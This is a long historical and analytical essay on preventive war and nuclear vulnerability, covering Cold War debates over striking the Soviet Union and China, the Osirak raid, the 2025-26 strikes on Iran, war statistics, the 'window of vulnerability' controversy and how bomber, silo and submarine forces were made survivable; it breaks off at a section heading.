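Talk of preventive war grew louder after the Soviet test, when American decline was easier to foresee. The historian Marc Trachtenberg's 1988 article *A "Wasting Asset"* shows that such talk went well beyond a few eccentric generals. The title refers to nuclear superiority, which officials expected to be worth less to them every year. Paul Nitze's State Department team drafted the policy paper NSC-68 with this in mind, working from February to April 1950 according to *America's Cold Warrior*. The paper forecast that by 1954 the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs, enough to do the United States serious damage in a surprise attack. The team still rejected preventive war. They thought most Americans would find it repugnant, and they doubted that a first blow would make the Kremlin surrender while the Soviet army could still overrun most of Eurasia.

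Truman punished people who argued for preventive war in public. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that Americans should be willing to become "aggressors for peace". The White House disowned the speech, and Matthews soon became ambassador to Ireland. The Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to. Truman said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

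Eisenhower took the idea more seriously in private. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state that if deterrence became too expensive to sustain, Americans might have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the most favourable moment. The following spring a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real threat. Eisenhower decided against it. He asked his officers what they would do with a victory that left starvation and ruin from the Elbe to Vladivostok. In August 1954 he told reporters he would not listen to anyone who seriously proposed such a war, and by the end of the year he had approved a policy that ruled out both preventive war and acts meant to provoke one.

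Trachtenberg finds that the shifting balance affected policy even though nobody attacked, an effect that a count of attacks alone would not show. In the winter of 1950–51, with rearmament barely begun, Washington avoided widening the Korean War because it feared a general war it was not ready to fight. By May 1953 the build-up had strengthened the American position, and the Eisenhower administration was prepared to extend the war to China, with nuclear weapons, if the armistice talks failed.

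### China, 1963–64 and 1969

John F. Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China might be intolerable, and his officials spent much of 1963 looking for ways to prevent it. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified files in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. The options included sabotage, a blockade, parachuting in commandos from Taiwan, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear strike. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

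A State Department planner, Robert Johnson, then argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance in Asia much less than people feared, and that bombing would at best delay China's program. His view prevailed. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, though they would reconsider if war with China broke out for other reasons. China tested its bomb on 16 October. Debris from the test showed that the bomb used enriched uranium. American intelligence had expected plutonium, so a raid based on that intelligence might well have missed the plant that made the bomb's fuel.

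Five years later the Soviet Union was considering an attack. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over a river island in March 1969 and clashed again in Xinjiang in August. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union struck China's nuclear sites. Soviet officials raised the same idea with other communist parties, and a journalist with KGB connections wrote about it in a London newspaper. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing in October and put their forces on alert.

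No attack came, and border talks opened on 20 October. The threats may have been a bluff to get China to negotiate, in which case they worked. But the Soviet Union had also left it late to strike without risking heavy losses. By 1969 China had a hydrogen bomb and some missiles that could reach Soviet cities in the Far East, and it could fight a long ground war even if a strike destroyed its laboratories.

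### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, and wrecked it. Israel had first tried diplomacy with France, and saboteurs, whom most accounts link to Israel, had blown up reactor parts in a French warehouse in 1979. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed the window was about to close. His government expected the reactor to be running within months, after which bombing it could spread radioactive material over Baghdad, and he feared losing the coming election to a party that would not act. The heads of Israeli military intelligence and the Mossad had doubts. The immediate consequences were mild. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid, and the United States delayed delivery of some aircraft for a few months.

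It is much less clear whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material, that French technicians and international inspectors would have noticed an attempt, and that before 1981 Iraq was only drifting towards a weapons programme. The raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to start a secret programme based on enriching uranium. It grew for ten years, and inspectors learned its full size only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War. Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam would have sought a bomb anyway and might have had one before he invaded Kuwait. That can't be tested, but the evidence that the raid hardened Iraq's intentions is better than the evidence that the reactor would soon have produced a bomb. Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 seems to have worked better, as Syria is not known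 to have started again.

### Iran, from June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later with strikes on the nuclear complexes at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Israel's attack was preventive, since the stated danger was a weapon that Iran might build, although Israel called the attack preemptive. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be operating.

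Estimates of the delay varied widely. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the delay at only a few months (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025). The Pentagon later said one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said "many years", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Some of the disagreement arose because the estimates measured different things. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* distinguishes the time Iran needs to rebuild its programme from the time it needs to make one weapon. A country that already has highly enriched uranium may be able to make a bomb without replacing three large plants.

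The most useful figures come from Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026). Before the strikes of June 2025, American agencies thought Iran could build a bomb within three to six months of deciding to. After the strikes they said nine months to a year, a delay of between three and nine months. The United States and Israel began a second war on 28 February 2026, but two months of it had not changed the estimate by May. That campaign concentrated on conventional forces and Iran's leadership, and few of the remaining nuclear targets could easily be reached by bombs. The setback may be larger than estimated, because Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, says the killings make it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

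These figures measure how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, so they don't show when it will have one. Nearly eighteen months after the first strikes, Iran has no known weapon, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that is due to the damage and how much to Iran's choices.

They also don't know where the uranium is. Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate that 265 to 287 kilograms lie buried at Isfahan, with up to 80 at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. Much of it is in cylinders the size of scuba tanks, which people could move without heavy equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) should check such material every month. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*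 (2026) reports that four Western governments complained in November 2026 that the agency "has lost continuity of knowledge" of the stockpile. Inspectors had also planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), they still don't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

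The attacks have therefore damaged the programme and hidden what is left of it. In Debs and Monteiro's model, hidden investment makes preventive war likely, so each round of bombing may add to the case for the next. Iran now says talks on monitoring cannot go ahead under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Anyone who sabotaged an AI programme would have the same trouble finding out what had survived.

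The effect on Iran's intentions may matter more than a few months' delay. The February attacks killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, whose religious ruling against nuclear weapons Iran had long cited. By September, Iran's own case for building a weapon was possibly growing, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that American intelligence analysts had concluded in July that the strikes were unlikely to soften Tehran's negotiating position. Diplomacy could still deal with Iran's enriched uranium, which bombing hasn't done. A draft memorandum in June called for Iran to dilute it at minimum, according to the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The two governments were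 negotiating again in November, but the uranium remains unaccounted for.

### Counting the wars

Preemptive wars are very rare. Dan Reiter's 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* examined all 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980. Reiter called a war preemptive if the attacker fought mainly because it expected to be attacked soon, usually within sixty days. Only three qualified: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. He suggests that leaders hold back partly because firing first harms them politically, as Israel's leaders knew in 1967 when they waited for weeks to see what Washington would accept.

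Preventive wars are more common and harder to count. In one list of 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon, 19 to 33 per cent are classed as preemptive or preventive, depending on the coding rules. The best estimate is 29 per cent, or about 23 wars. If only about three were preemptive, then roughly twenty were preventive, although the two lists don't match exactly. The combined share is 15 to 18 per cent for 1815–1900 and 30 to 39 per cent after 1945. The ranges are wide because a government that fears decline usually has other reasons to fight as well, which makes its wars hard to classify.

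In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow argued that states seldom attack through such windows, and he doubted that fear of decline has much effect by itself. Germany is the standard example. It did not attack in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, and France would have had to fight almost alone. Germany went to war in 1914, when Russia was stronger.

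Dale Copeland draws almost the opposite lesson from Germany. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), he argues that great wars usually begin when a dominant military power believes it is about to decline steeply, and he tests this on the two world wars, Cold War crises and several older conflicts. On his account, German leaders waited until their army was at its peak and they expected Russia to overtake it within a few years. A state that still expects to grow may let the most favourable moment pass, then attack under worse conditions once it no longer expects to grow. This fits the condition for preventive war better than Lebow's test does, because that condition depends on the expected loss and very little on how good the odds once were.

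Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) also gives windows more weight, though he thinks governments often exaggerate them. Japan in 1941 shows how a window can push even the weaker side to attack. Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941 to 30 per cent by 1944, and an American embargo was draining their oil reserves. Levy, a political scientist who has written on preventive war since the 1980s, says historians' accounts show preventive reasoning in many decisions for war, which is a weaker claim than Copeland's and probably a safer one.

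*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) is the main statistical study of attacks on nuclear programmes. It covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack when they believed that the other government might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Fuhrmann and Kreps found little evidence that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers.

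### Why governments held back

The cases above seem at first to contradict that last finding. The Soviet Union and China could both have answered a strike with enormous armies, and nobody attacked them. Iraq, Syria and Iran were weaker, and Israel or the United States attacked them. The difference may lie partly in what Fuhrmann and Kreps counted. Their data include China in 1964 because Washington seriously considered attacking it, so they reflect how much a programme frightened its rivals as well as whether those rivals attacked. The Iranian case supports the finding more directly. Iran restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, which blocked about a fifth of the world's oil supply, and American strikes were still continuing in July.

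Doubt about success explains most of the restraint before 1950. A committee had told the Joint Chiefs that their bombs would not win the war, and Truman's moral objections were compatible with that judgment. In the case of China in 1964, officials doubted that an attack would succeed, but they also saw little value in success because they had come to think they could live with a Chinese bomb.

Allies made an American attack more difficult. The bombers needed bases abroad, especially in Britain, and Soviet retaliation would have hit Western Europe first. When Truman told reporters in November 1950 that using the atomic bomb in Korea was under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days.

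Some writers attribute American restraint mostly to an aversion to starting wars. The aversion was real, and it helped determine who could argue for preventive war without losing their job. But its effect is hard to separate from that of expected losses, since both discouraged an attack in the early Cold War. Where the two conflicted, as over Iran in 2025, the United States attacked. Moral objections are probably most effective at preventing an attack that already looks unpromising.

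The role of luck is harder to judge. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, told a presidential adviser in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. He said this was his policy even if it was not the nation's, but he never thought he saw them massing.

### The wars that did not happen

All these counts start from events that left records. Reiter's figure of three in 67 is the share of wars that were preemptive, but a government in a crisis needs to know the share of dangerous crises that end in preemption. There is no agreed list of crises in which both sides feared a surprise attack. Three preemptive wars would make the risk 1 per cent if there have been 300 such crises, but 30 per cent if there have been only ten.

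The record can also miss cases in which a window affected what a state did. A threat of preventive attack may persuade a state never to start a weapons programme, leaving no programme or war for historians to find. A declining state may quietly accept bad terms, or consider an attack in a meeting where nobody took minutes. American restraint looks unusually well reasoned partly because Washington has opened so many of its files. Much of the Soviet record for 1969 is still closed, and some of the best evidence that Moscow thought about attacking China is an American note of what a Soviet diplomat asked over lunch.

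## How real was the American "window of vulnerability"?

In the late 1970s many American officials and defence experts believed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy nearly all of the United States' land-based missiles in one attack. They expected this "window of vulnerability", as they called it, to open in the early 1980s and close when new American missiles arrived some years later. Historians can now check that belief against Soviet records, and most of it was wrong, although the trend behind it was real.

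### How the alarm began

The missiles in question were about 1,000 Minutemen, each in its own underground silo. When each missile carried only one warhead, attacking silos made little sense, because the attacker would use up at least one missile for each one it destroyed. But a missile with ten separately targeted warheads could threaten five silos, with two warheads for each. The United States deployed multi-warhead missiles first. The Soviet Union followed in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force.

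Paul Nitze, whose team had drafted NSC-68 in 1950, became the best-known person to raise the alarm. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976 that Soviet leaders, unlike American ones, did not regard nuclear war as unthinkable. The same year George H. W. Bush, the director of the CIA, let a group of outsiders write a rival assessment using the same raw intelligence as government analysts. The historian Richard Pipes led the group, which became known as Team B, and Nitze was an adviser. In the introduction to their report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the members acknowledged that they were known for taking a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did, and that they had worked for twelve weeks at most. They concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

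Someone leaked the findings to the press after Jimmy Carter won the 1976 election. Nitze and other former officials then used a pressure group, the Committee on the Present Danger, to campaign for more weapons and against Carter's arms control treaty. By September 1981 the idea of a window of vulnerability was commonplace. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981) interpreted Henry Kissinger as predicting five to seven dangerous years.

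### From the silos to surrender

Losing the silos would not by itself have lost a war. *America's Cold Warrior* devotes a chapter, *The Nitze Scenario*, to the sequence that Nitze feared would follow:

1. The Soviet Union moves people out of its cities or into shelters, then fires about 210 of its 1,400 intercontinental missiles at the American silos. It destroys 90 per cent of them and avoids American cities.
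2. The president still has submarines and bombers. But the submarines' missiles are too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos and the bombers take hours to arrive, so the only prompt reply is to attack Soviet cities.
3. The Soviet Union has more than 1,000 missiles left, and would answer by destroying American cities.
4. The president surrenders, to save perhaps 100 million American lives.

The New York Review of Books attributed the same reasoning to the Defense Department. Hardly anyone thought surrender was likely. Nitze worried mainly that both governments would foresee the sequence, so the president would back down in a serious crisis, as Khrushchev had over Cuba in 1962. The Soviet Union could then benefit from the window without attacking.

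Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, argued about this with Nitze in August 1977. Nitze thought leaders would act differently if they expected 100 million Soviet and 70 million American casualties than if they expected the reverse. Brown doubted that anyone could distinguish between two catastrophes of that size and thought the estimates were far too uncertain to support the comparison. His objection is hard to answer because Soviet leaders would have had to stake their country on a president's restraint after some 2,000 nuclear explosions on American soil, which would probably have killed millions through fallout alone.

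### The arithmetic

The claim that 90 per cent of the missiles would be lost assumes that two warheads are sent to each silo. If each warhead destroys the silo with probability p, independently of the other, the silo survives with probability (1 − p)². When p is 0.7, this is 0.09, so about 90 of 1,000 missiles survive. When p is 0.9, only 10 survive. The figure of 210 attacking missiles also assumes two warheads for every American silo, with each missile carrying ten.

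The value of p depends heavily on accuracy. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable, C, which is the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. If an explosion within a distance R destroys the silo, then

p = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

For a half-megaton warhead and a silo that can withstand a pressure of 1,500 pounds per square inch (psi), R is roughly 330 metres. American analysts thought the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s had a C of 220 to 280 metres. At 250 metres, p is 0.70. Soviet planners used a figure of 350 to 400 metres. At 375 metres, p is only 0.42, and about 340 silos survive two warheads each. A 125-metre error in estimating accuracy therefore changes the number of surviving missiles almost fourfold.

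Some attacking missiles would also fail on the way. If 15 per cent did, the number of survivors would rise from 90 to about 160 on the American accuracy figure, and from 340 to about 420 on the Soviet one.

The assumption that warheads succeed or fail independently is doubtful too. The first explosion at a silo throws up debris and radiation that can destroy the second warhead as it arrives, an effect known as fratricide. The attacker can wait longer between the two, but that gives any missile that survived the first warhead more time to launch. Wartime accuracy was also unknown. The Soviet Union tested its missiles over about 6,300 kilometres of its own territory, but in an attack they would have flown 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres on an untested route. An unforeseen error on that route could have pushed every warhead off target in the same direction.

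A shared error of this kind matters more than the average suggests. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.9 for every warhead or 0.5 for every warhead. The average is still 0.7, but the attack now leaves either 10 missiles or 250, and the planner cannot find out which without starting the war. John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin argued in *Strategic Vulnerability* (1976) that a Soviet planner could not rely on the results of the standard calculation. American planners who aimed at Soviet silos had the same difficulties, and Leitenberg (2026) treats reliability, bias and fratricide as constraints on American forces.

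In a recent simulation described in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, between 102 and 205 of today's 400 American silo-based missiles survived Russian strikes, depending on the size of the attack. That many survived even though the simulation assumed no failures and no warheads lost to the explosions of others.

### The forces outside the silos

The silos held less than a third of the warheads on American long-range missiles. In 1983 land-based missiles carried about 2,150 warheads and submarines about 5,000. Nitze himself expected a Soviet attack to destroy half the bombers and 35 per cent of the submarine-launched missiles, which would still have left more than 3,000 warheads at sea.

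The Soviet Union would also have struggled to hit the silos and the bomber bases at the same time. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), which Ronald Reagan appointed under the retired general Brent Scowcroft, explained that Soviet submarines close to the American coast could hit the bomber bases well before missiles from the Soviet Union reached the silos. If the Soviet Union launched both attacks at once, the president would have more than a quarter of an hour after the bomber bases were hit to launch the Minutemen before the silos were hit. If the submarines delayed their launch so that both attacks landed together, the Americans would detect the earlier launches from the Soviet Union and most of the alert bombers would escape.

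The president might not even have waited for the first explosion, because in the late 1970s the United States added a launch-under-attack option to its war plan, which meant firing the Minutemen once sensors reported incoming missiles. William Odom, an officer on Carter's national security staff, objected that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the Minutemen would hit Soviet silos that were already empty (National Security Archive, 2019). These are good reasons not to rely on the option, but a Soviet planner could not have assumed that the Americans would not use it.

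Scowcroft's commission still believed that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all the silos, if they were considered in isolation. It nevertheless recommended putting 100 new MX missiles, the most accurate the United States had, into existing Minuteman silos. It reasoned that the bombers and the silos protected each other, and that Soviet planners could not be sure of destroying the missiles before they were launched.

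### The Soviet side

*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) compares American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy with Soviet test results, using the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. The first Soviet multi-warhead missiles had a circular error probable of 650 to 700 metres. American intelligence had overestimated their accuracy by putting the figure at 470 metres, and Team B's criticism pushed most estimates further from the truth, to about 400 metres.

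In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of these missiles. American analysts apparently mistook them for the next generation, which they had not expected until the early or middle 1980s, and credited them with that generation's accuracy. The Soviet Union did not decide to develop missiles accurate to 220 metres until 1983, and it first deployed them in 1988. Podvig estimates that in 1991 Soviet forces were barely as capable of destroying silos as American intelligence had reported a decade earlier.

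He also concludes that Soviet missiles could never have destroyed most of the Minuteman force. This seems too strong, because they were reported in 1981 to be able to destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the silos. It is safer to say the threat arrived about ten years late, after the supposed period of danger and as the Cold War was ending.

The evidence on Soviet intentions points the same way. After a long internal dispute around 1970, Soviet leaders chose to put multi-warhead missiles in hardened silos so that enough would survive to retaliate. They spent heavily on mobile missiles and on electronics that would work after nearby nuclear explosions. They also tested a far more accurate guided warhead but shelved it in 1980, which would be odd if they were preparing to attack American silos. Podvig attributes much of the build-up to the momentum of the arms industry. Leaders approved three different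 multi-warhead missiles largely to satisfy rival design bureaus.

One adviser's papers can't rule out a secret plan for a first strike. But the test results are much harder to explain away than testimony about motives, and interviews with senior Soviet officers after the Cold War agree with Podvig's account.

### The case for the alarm

The people who raised the alarm were right that silos would become easier to destroy. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, called Nitze's scenarios "highly implausible" in 1978 but thought the vulnerability of the Minutemen "unpleasantly real". In the late 1980s a physics review, *ICBM vulnerability*, concluded that American silos might still survive an attack but would certainly be vulnerable by the mid-1990s. New missiles take about a decade to develop, so a government that waited for proof would have had none ready when the silos became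 vulnerable.

American intelligence had also erred in the other direction, repeatedly underestimating in the later 1960s how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. Team B blamed "mirror-imaging", assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did, and the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits Team B with exposing that fault. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* accepts that outside review was legitimate and that some of the technical criticisms were valid. The committee objected that the panel on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion.

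Nitze's political argument does not depend on the exact number of surviving missiles. If leaders on both sides believed that the Soviet Union was ahead, that belief could have affected a crisis whether or not it was true. But there is little sign that Soviet leaders believed it. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which was not a dovish publication, called the window thesis "exclusively Western" in 1981 and said that no Soviet authority could be cited in support of it. The Committee on the Present Danger may have done more than the missiles to create such a belief by announcing that a president would have to back down.

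### The same mistakes, three times

Americans had already had two similar scares. At an air show in 1955, the Soviet air force seems to have flown the same few bombers past the crowd more than once. American analysts projected a large fleet from these sightings and from their estimates of what Soviet factories could produce. Flights by U-2 spy planes soon cast doubt on this "bomber gap". Fears of a "missile gap" followed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 and Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles. Satellite photographs ended those fears in 1961.

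| What Americans estimated | Estimate | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers around 1960 | Up to 800 | Fewer than 200 |
| Intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s | Up to 500 | About 4 in 1961 |
| Error of the improved missiles of the late 1970s | 220–280 metres | 350–400 metres |
| Strength of missile silos | 5,000 psi or more | 1,500 psi at most |
| Backfire bombers by early 1984 (Team B) | 500 | 235 |
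| Land-based missile warheads by 1988 | About 10,000 | 6,200–6,500 planned |

In all three scares, people counted weapons when they should have asked what an attack would achieve. In the 1970s the favourite measure was throw-weight, the total load that a side's missiles could carry. The Soviet advantage in throw-weight was large, but it would not have helped the Soviet Union survive retaliation by 3,000 warheads from American submarines. People who looked only at the silos could easily miss this.

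Analysts also mistook Soviet capabilities for plans. Team B argued that a government that built shelters and hardened its command posts must expect to win a nuclear war, but a government that only feared one would do the same. By Team B's own account, Soviet doctrine was to be ready to strike preemptively if war appeared imminent. The surrender scenario instead requires a Soviet leader who chooses to start a nuclear war because the odds look good.

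Secrecy made both errors worse, because people assumed Soviet strength where they lacked information. The clearest example is Team B's treatment of submarines. American intelligence had found no Soviet system that could track missile submarines across the open ocean. Team B found this absence "difficult to understand" given how much the Soviet Union was spending on research, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed such a system undetected. By that reasoning, no evidence could have been reassuring. Anyone estimating a rival's unreleased AI models will be tempted to reason the same way.

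The mistake about the 1977 missile tests also belongs on the list. A window of vulnerability is a specific period, so an analyst who describes a weapon correctly but expects it ten years too early has still misjudged the window. The pessimistic assumptions also compound one another. An estimate that combines the highest plausible accuracy, perfect timing and no fratricide describes an attack far more effective than any the Soviet Union could have expected to carry out.

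### What the false alarms cost

The bomber and missile gaps helped to justify a large American build-up. By the end of 1961 the United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Kennedy then approved the 1,000 Minutemen that later seemed vulnerable.

Fear of a window of vulnerability produced the MX missile. Under Carter, the Pentagon planned to move 200 of the missiles among 5,000 shelters on 8,000 miles of special roads, so that Soviet planners would not know where to aim. Nevada and Utah, where the system would have been built, refused to house it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*. By April 1983 the government had spent more than $5 billion on the MX without flying one. That month Reagan endorsed the Scowcroft plan, which included placing 100 missiles in existing silos, according to the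 Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces put the cost of that deployment at $14.6 billion over five years, in 1982 dollars. The United States eventually deployed 50. The same fears strengthened the case for the Trident II submarine missile and for Reagan's plan to build missile defences.

The United States meant the new weapons to close a window of vulnerability that was mostly imaginary, but they made Soviet silos, which were already vulnerable, even less safe. Podvig estimates that in 1979 about 300 Soviet land-based missiles could have survived an American first strike, about 40 per cent fewer than American intelligence believed, and that the number fell as the United States deployed more accurate missiles.

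The Pentagon also adopted launch under attack for all its silo-based missiles as an "interim" measure, and according to the Arms Control Association, the policy remains in effect about fifty years later. A president who receives a warning may still have only minutes to decide whether it is real.

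## How were nuclear forces made safe from a first strike?

A state that fears a first strike can protect its forces without the enemy's agreement. It can spread its weapons out, bury them, hide them at sea or keep them ready to leave at short notice. The United States did all of this between 1957 and the late 1960s, and the Soviet Union followed some years later. Some of these measures let a government absorb an attack and then retaliate, while others only let it retaliate faster, so it had to rely on its radars to warn of an attack correctly.

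### Why equal numbers do not deter

In the late 1950s most Western writers on defence thought nuclear weapons had made a major war nearly impossible, because each side could destroy the other. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, disputed this in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He pointed out that an enemy planning a surprise attack cares about which of its target's forces would survive. One old bomb might destroy a great many modern bombers on the ground. A state therefore needs second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked, and matching the enemy missile for missile doesn't provide it.

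The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had 10,000 missiles and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter imagined the ten bombers at ten separate places, in shelters so strong that a missile would destroy one only if its crater reached the shelter. Even then, each bomber would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, because the attacker could fire 1,000 missiles at each shelter. If each missile has a 1.4 per cent chance of landing close enough, the chance that all 1,000 miss is 0.986 to the power of 1,000, or roughly one in a million.

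Dispersal alone also favoured the attacker on cost. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost about $500 million over five years, while a Soviet missile that might destroy it cost $16 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

### Six hurdles

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

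1. It must operate in peacetime for years, at a cost the country can afford, without dangerous accidents or false alarms.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Someone must decide to retaliate and get the order to the crews.
4. The weapons must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission. Most American bombers of the time needed overseas bases for this, at least on the way home.
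5. They must get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
6. They must destroy the target despite shelters and evacuation. Wohlstetter reckoned that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000, but that good blast shelters would raise the number to about 60.

If a force loses half its strength at each of the last five hurdles, only 3 per cent of it is effective. No single weapon did well at all six hurdles. Polaris, the submarine missile then in development, looked strong at the second. But its submarines would have serious trouble receiving orders, and its small payload would make it less effective against shelters.

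Wohlstetter's reasoning has held up better than his forecast. He feared that the United States might be unable to deter an attack at critical moments in the 1960s, but the missile gap turned out not to exist. He also thought uncertainty hurt the defender much more than the attacker, who can choose when to strike. The later dispute over silos showed that the attacker faces serious uncertainty too, because it can't rehearse a mass strike.

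### Bombers on the ground and in the air

Soviet bombers could have caught most of the American bomber force on its airfields in the mid-1950s. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran that force, began a ground alert on 1 October 1957, with crews living near loaded aircraft and ready to take off within 15 minutes. According to SAC's official history (1991), 11 per cent of its bombers and tankers were on alert in 1957, a third in 1960 and half by July 1961. SAC also split its B-52 wings of 45 aircraft into wings of 15 at separate bases, which gave Soviet planners more targets and got the bombers off the ground sooner. The ground alert lasted until September 1991.

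Ground alert works only if somebody notices the attack in time, so SAC needed to be able to launch bombers on doubtful evidence without starting a war. Under its "fail-safe" rule, bombers turned back unless they received an order to continue. Wohlstetter explained that if crews instead continued unless recalled, one broken radio during a false alarm could lead a single bomber to start a war.

SAC also kept some armed B-52s in the air. General Thomas Power began regular airborne alerts in 1958 so that bombers would survive even if an attack destroyed every SAC airfield, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*. Crews had flown more than 6,000 of these missions by early 1961, and at times 12 armed bombers were in the air at once (Air Force Magazine, 2011). The flights also risked accidents. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker near Palomares in Spain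 and dropped four hydrogen bombs, one of them into the sea. Another B-52 crashed in Greenland in January 1968, and the Pentagon ended the flights.

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, defended airborne alert against the charge that it made war more likely. He distinguished systems prone to accidents from systems prone to accidental war. A crash over Spain is terrible, but a government with bombers safely in the air is under less pressure to act on a strange radar signal. Its enemy knows this and can be calmer too. In terms of Schelling's earlier model, airborne alert reduces the advantage of striking first, while ground alert does so only as long as the warning system works.

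### Silos and submarines

The first American intercontinental missile went on alert in October 1959 in an above-ground launcher, where even a distant explosion could wreck it. The Titan I, on alert from April 1962, stood in an underground silo, but its crew had to raise it to the surface to fire. The Minuteman, which burned solid fuel, could launch from inside its silo. The United States put the first one on alert on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, and had 1,000 by 1967. To destroy a missile in its silo, an attacker had to land a warhead close to it, and early Soviet missiles were too inaccurate to do that reliably.

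Silos had two drawbacks. They couldn't move, which is why more accurate Soviet missiles caused such alarm in the 1970s. The missiles in them were also very quick to launch. During the Cuban crisis, the secretary of the Air Force assured Kennedy that safety precautions would make the first Minuteman missiles take hours to fire, but according to the National Security Archive, crews could have fired them immediately.

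Missile submarines were hard to target because they had no fixed location. The first Polaris submarine left on patrol in November 1960 with 16 missiles, and the last of 41 boats entered service in 1967. A submarine could stay underwater for weeks and fire without surfacing. At sea, it could survive a strike on the United States without any warning.

Missile submarines still needed orders, which were hard to send to a submerged boat. The Navy also left coded locks off its missiles and relied on procedures that required several officers and much of the crew to cooperate. Soviet submarines created another new danger. Once they patrolled off the American coast in the late 1960s, their missiles could reach bomber bases and Washington within minutes. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Carter's aide William Odom to report a missile launch off Oregon. The report was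 false. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a note in which Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

### Command posts and locks

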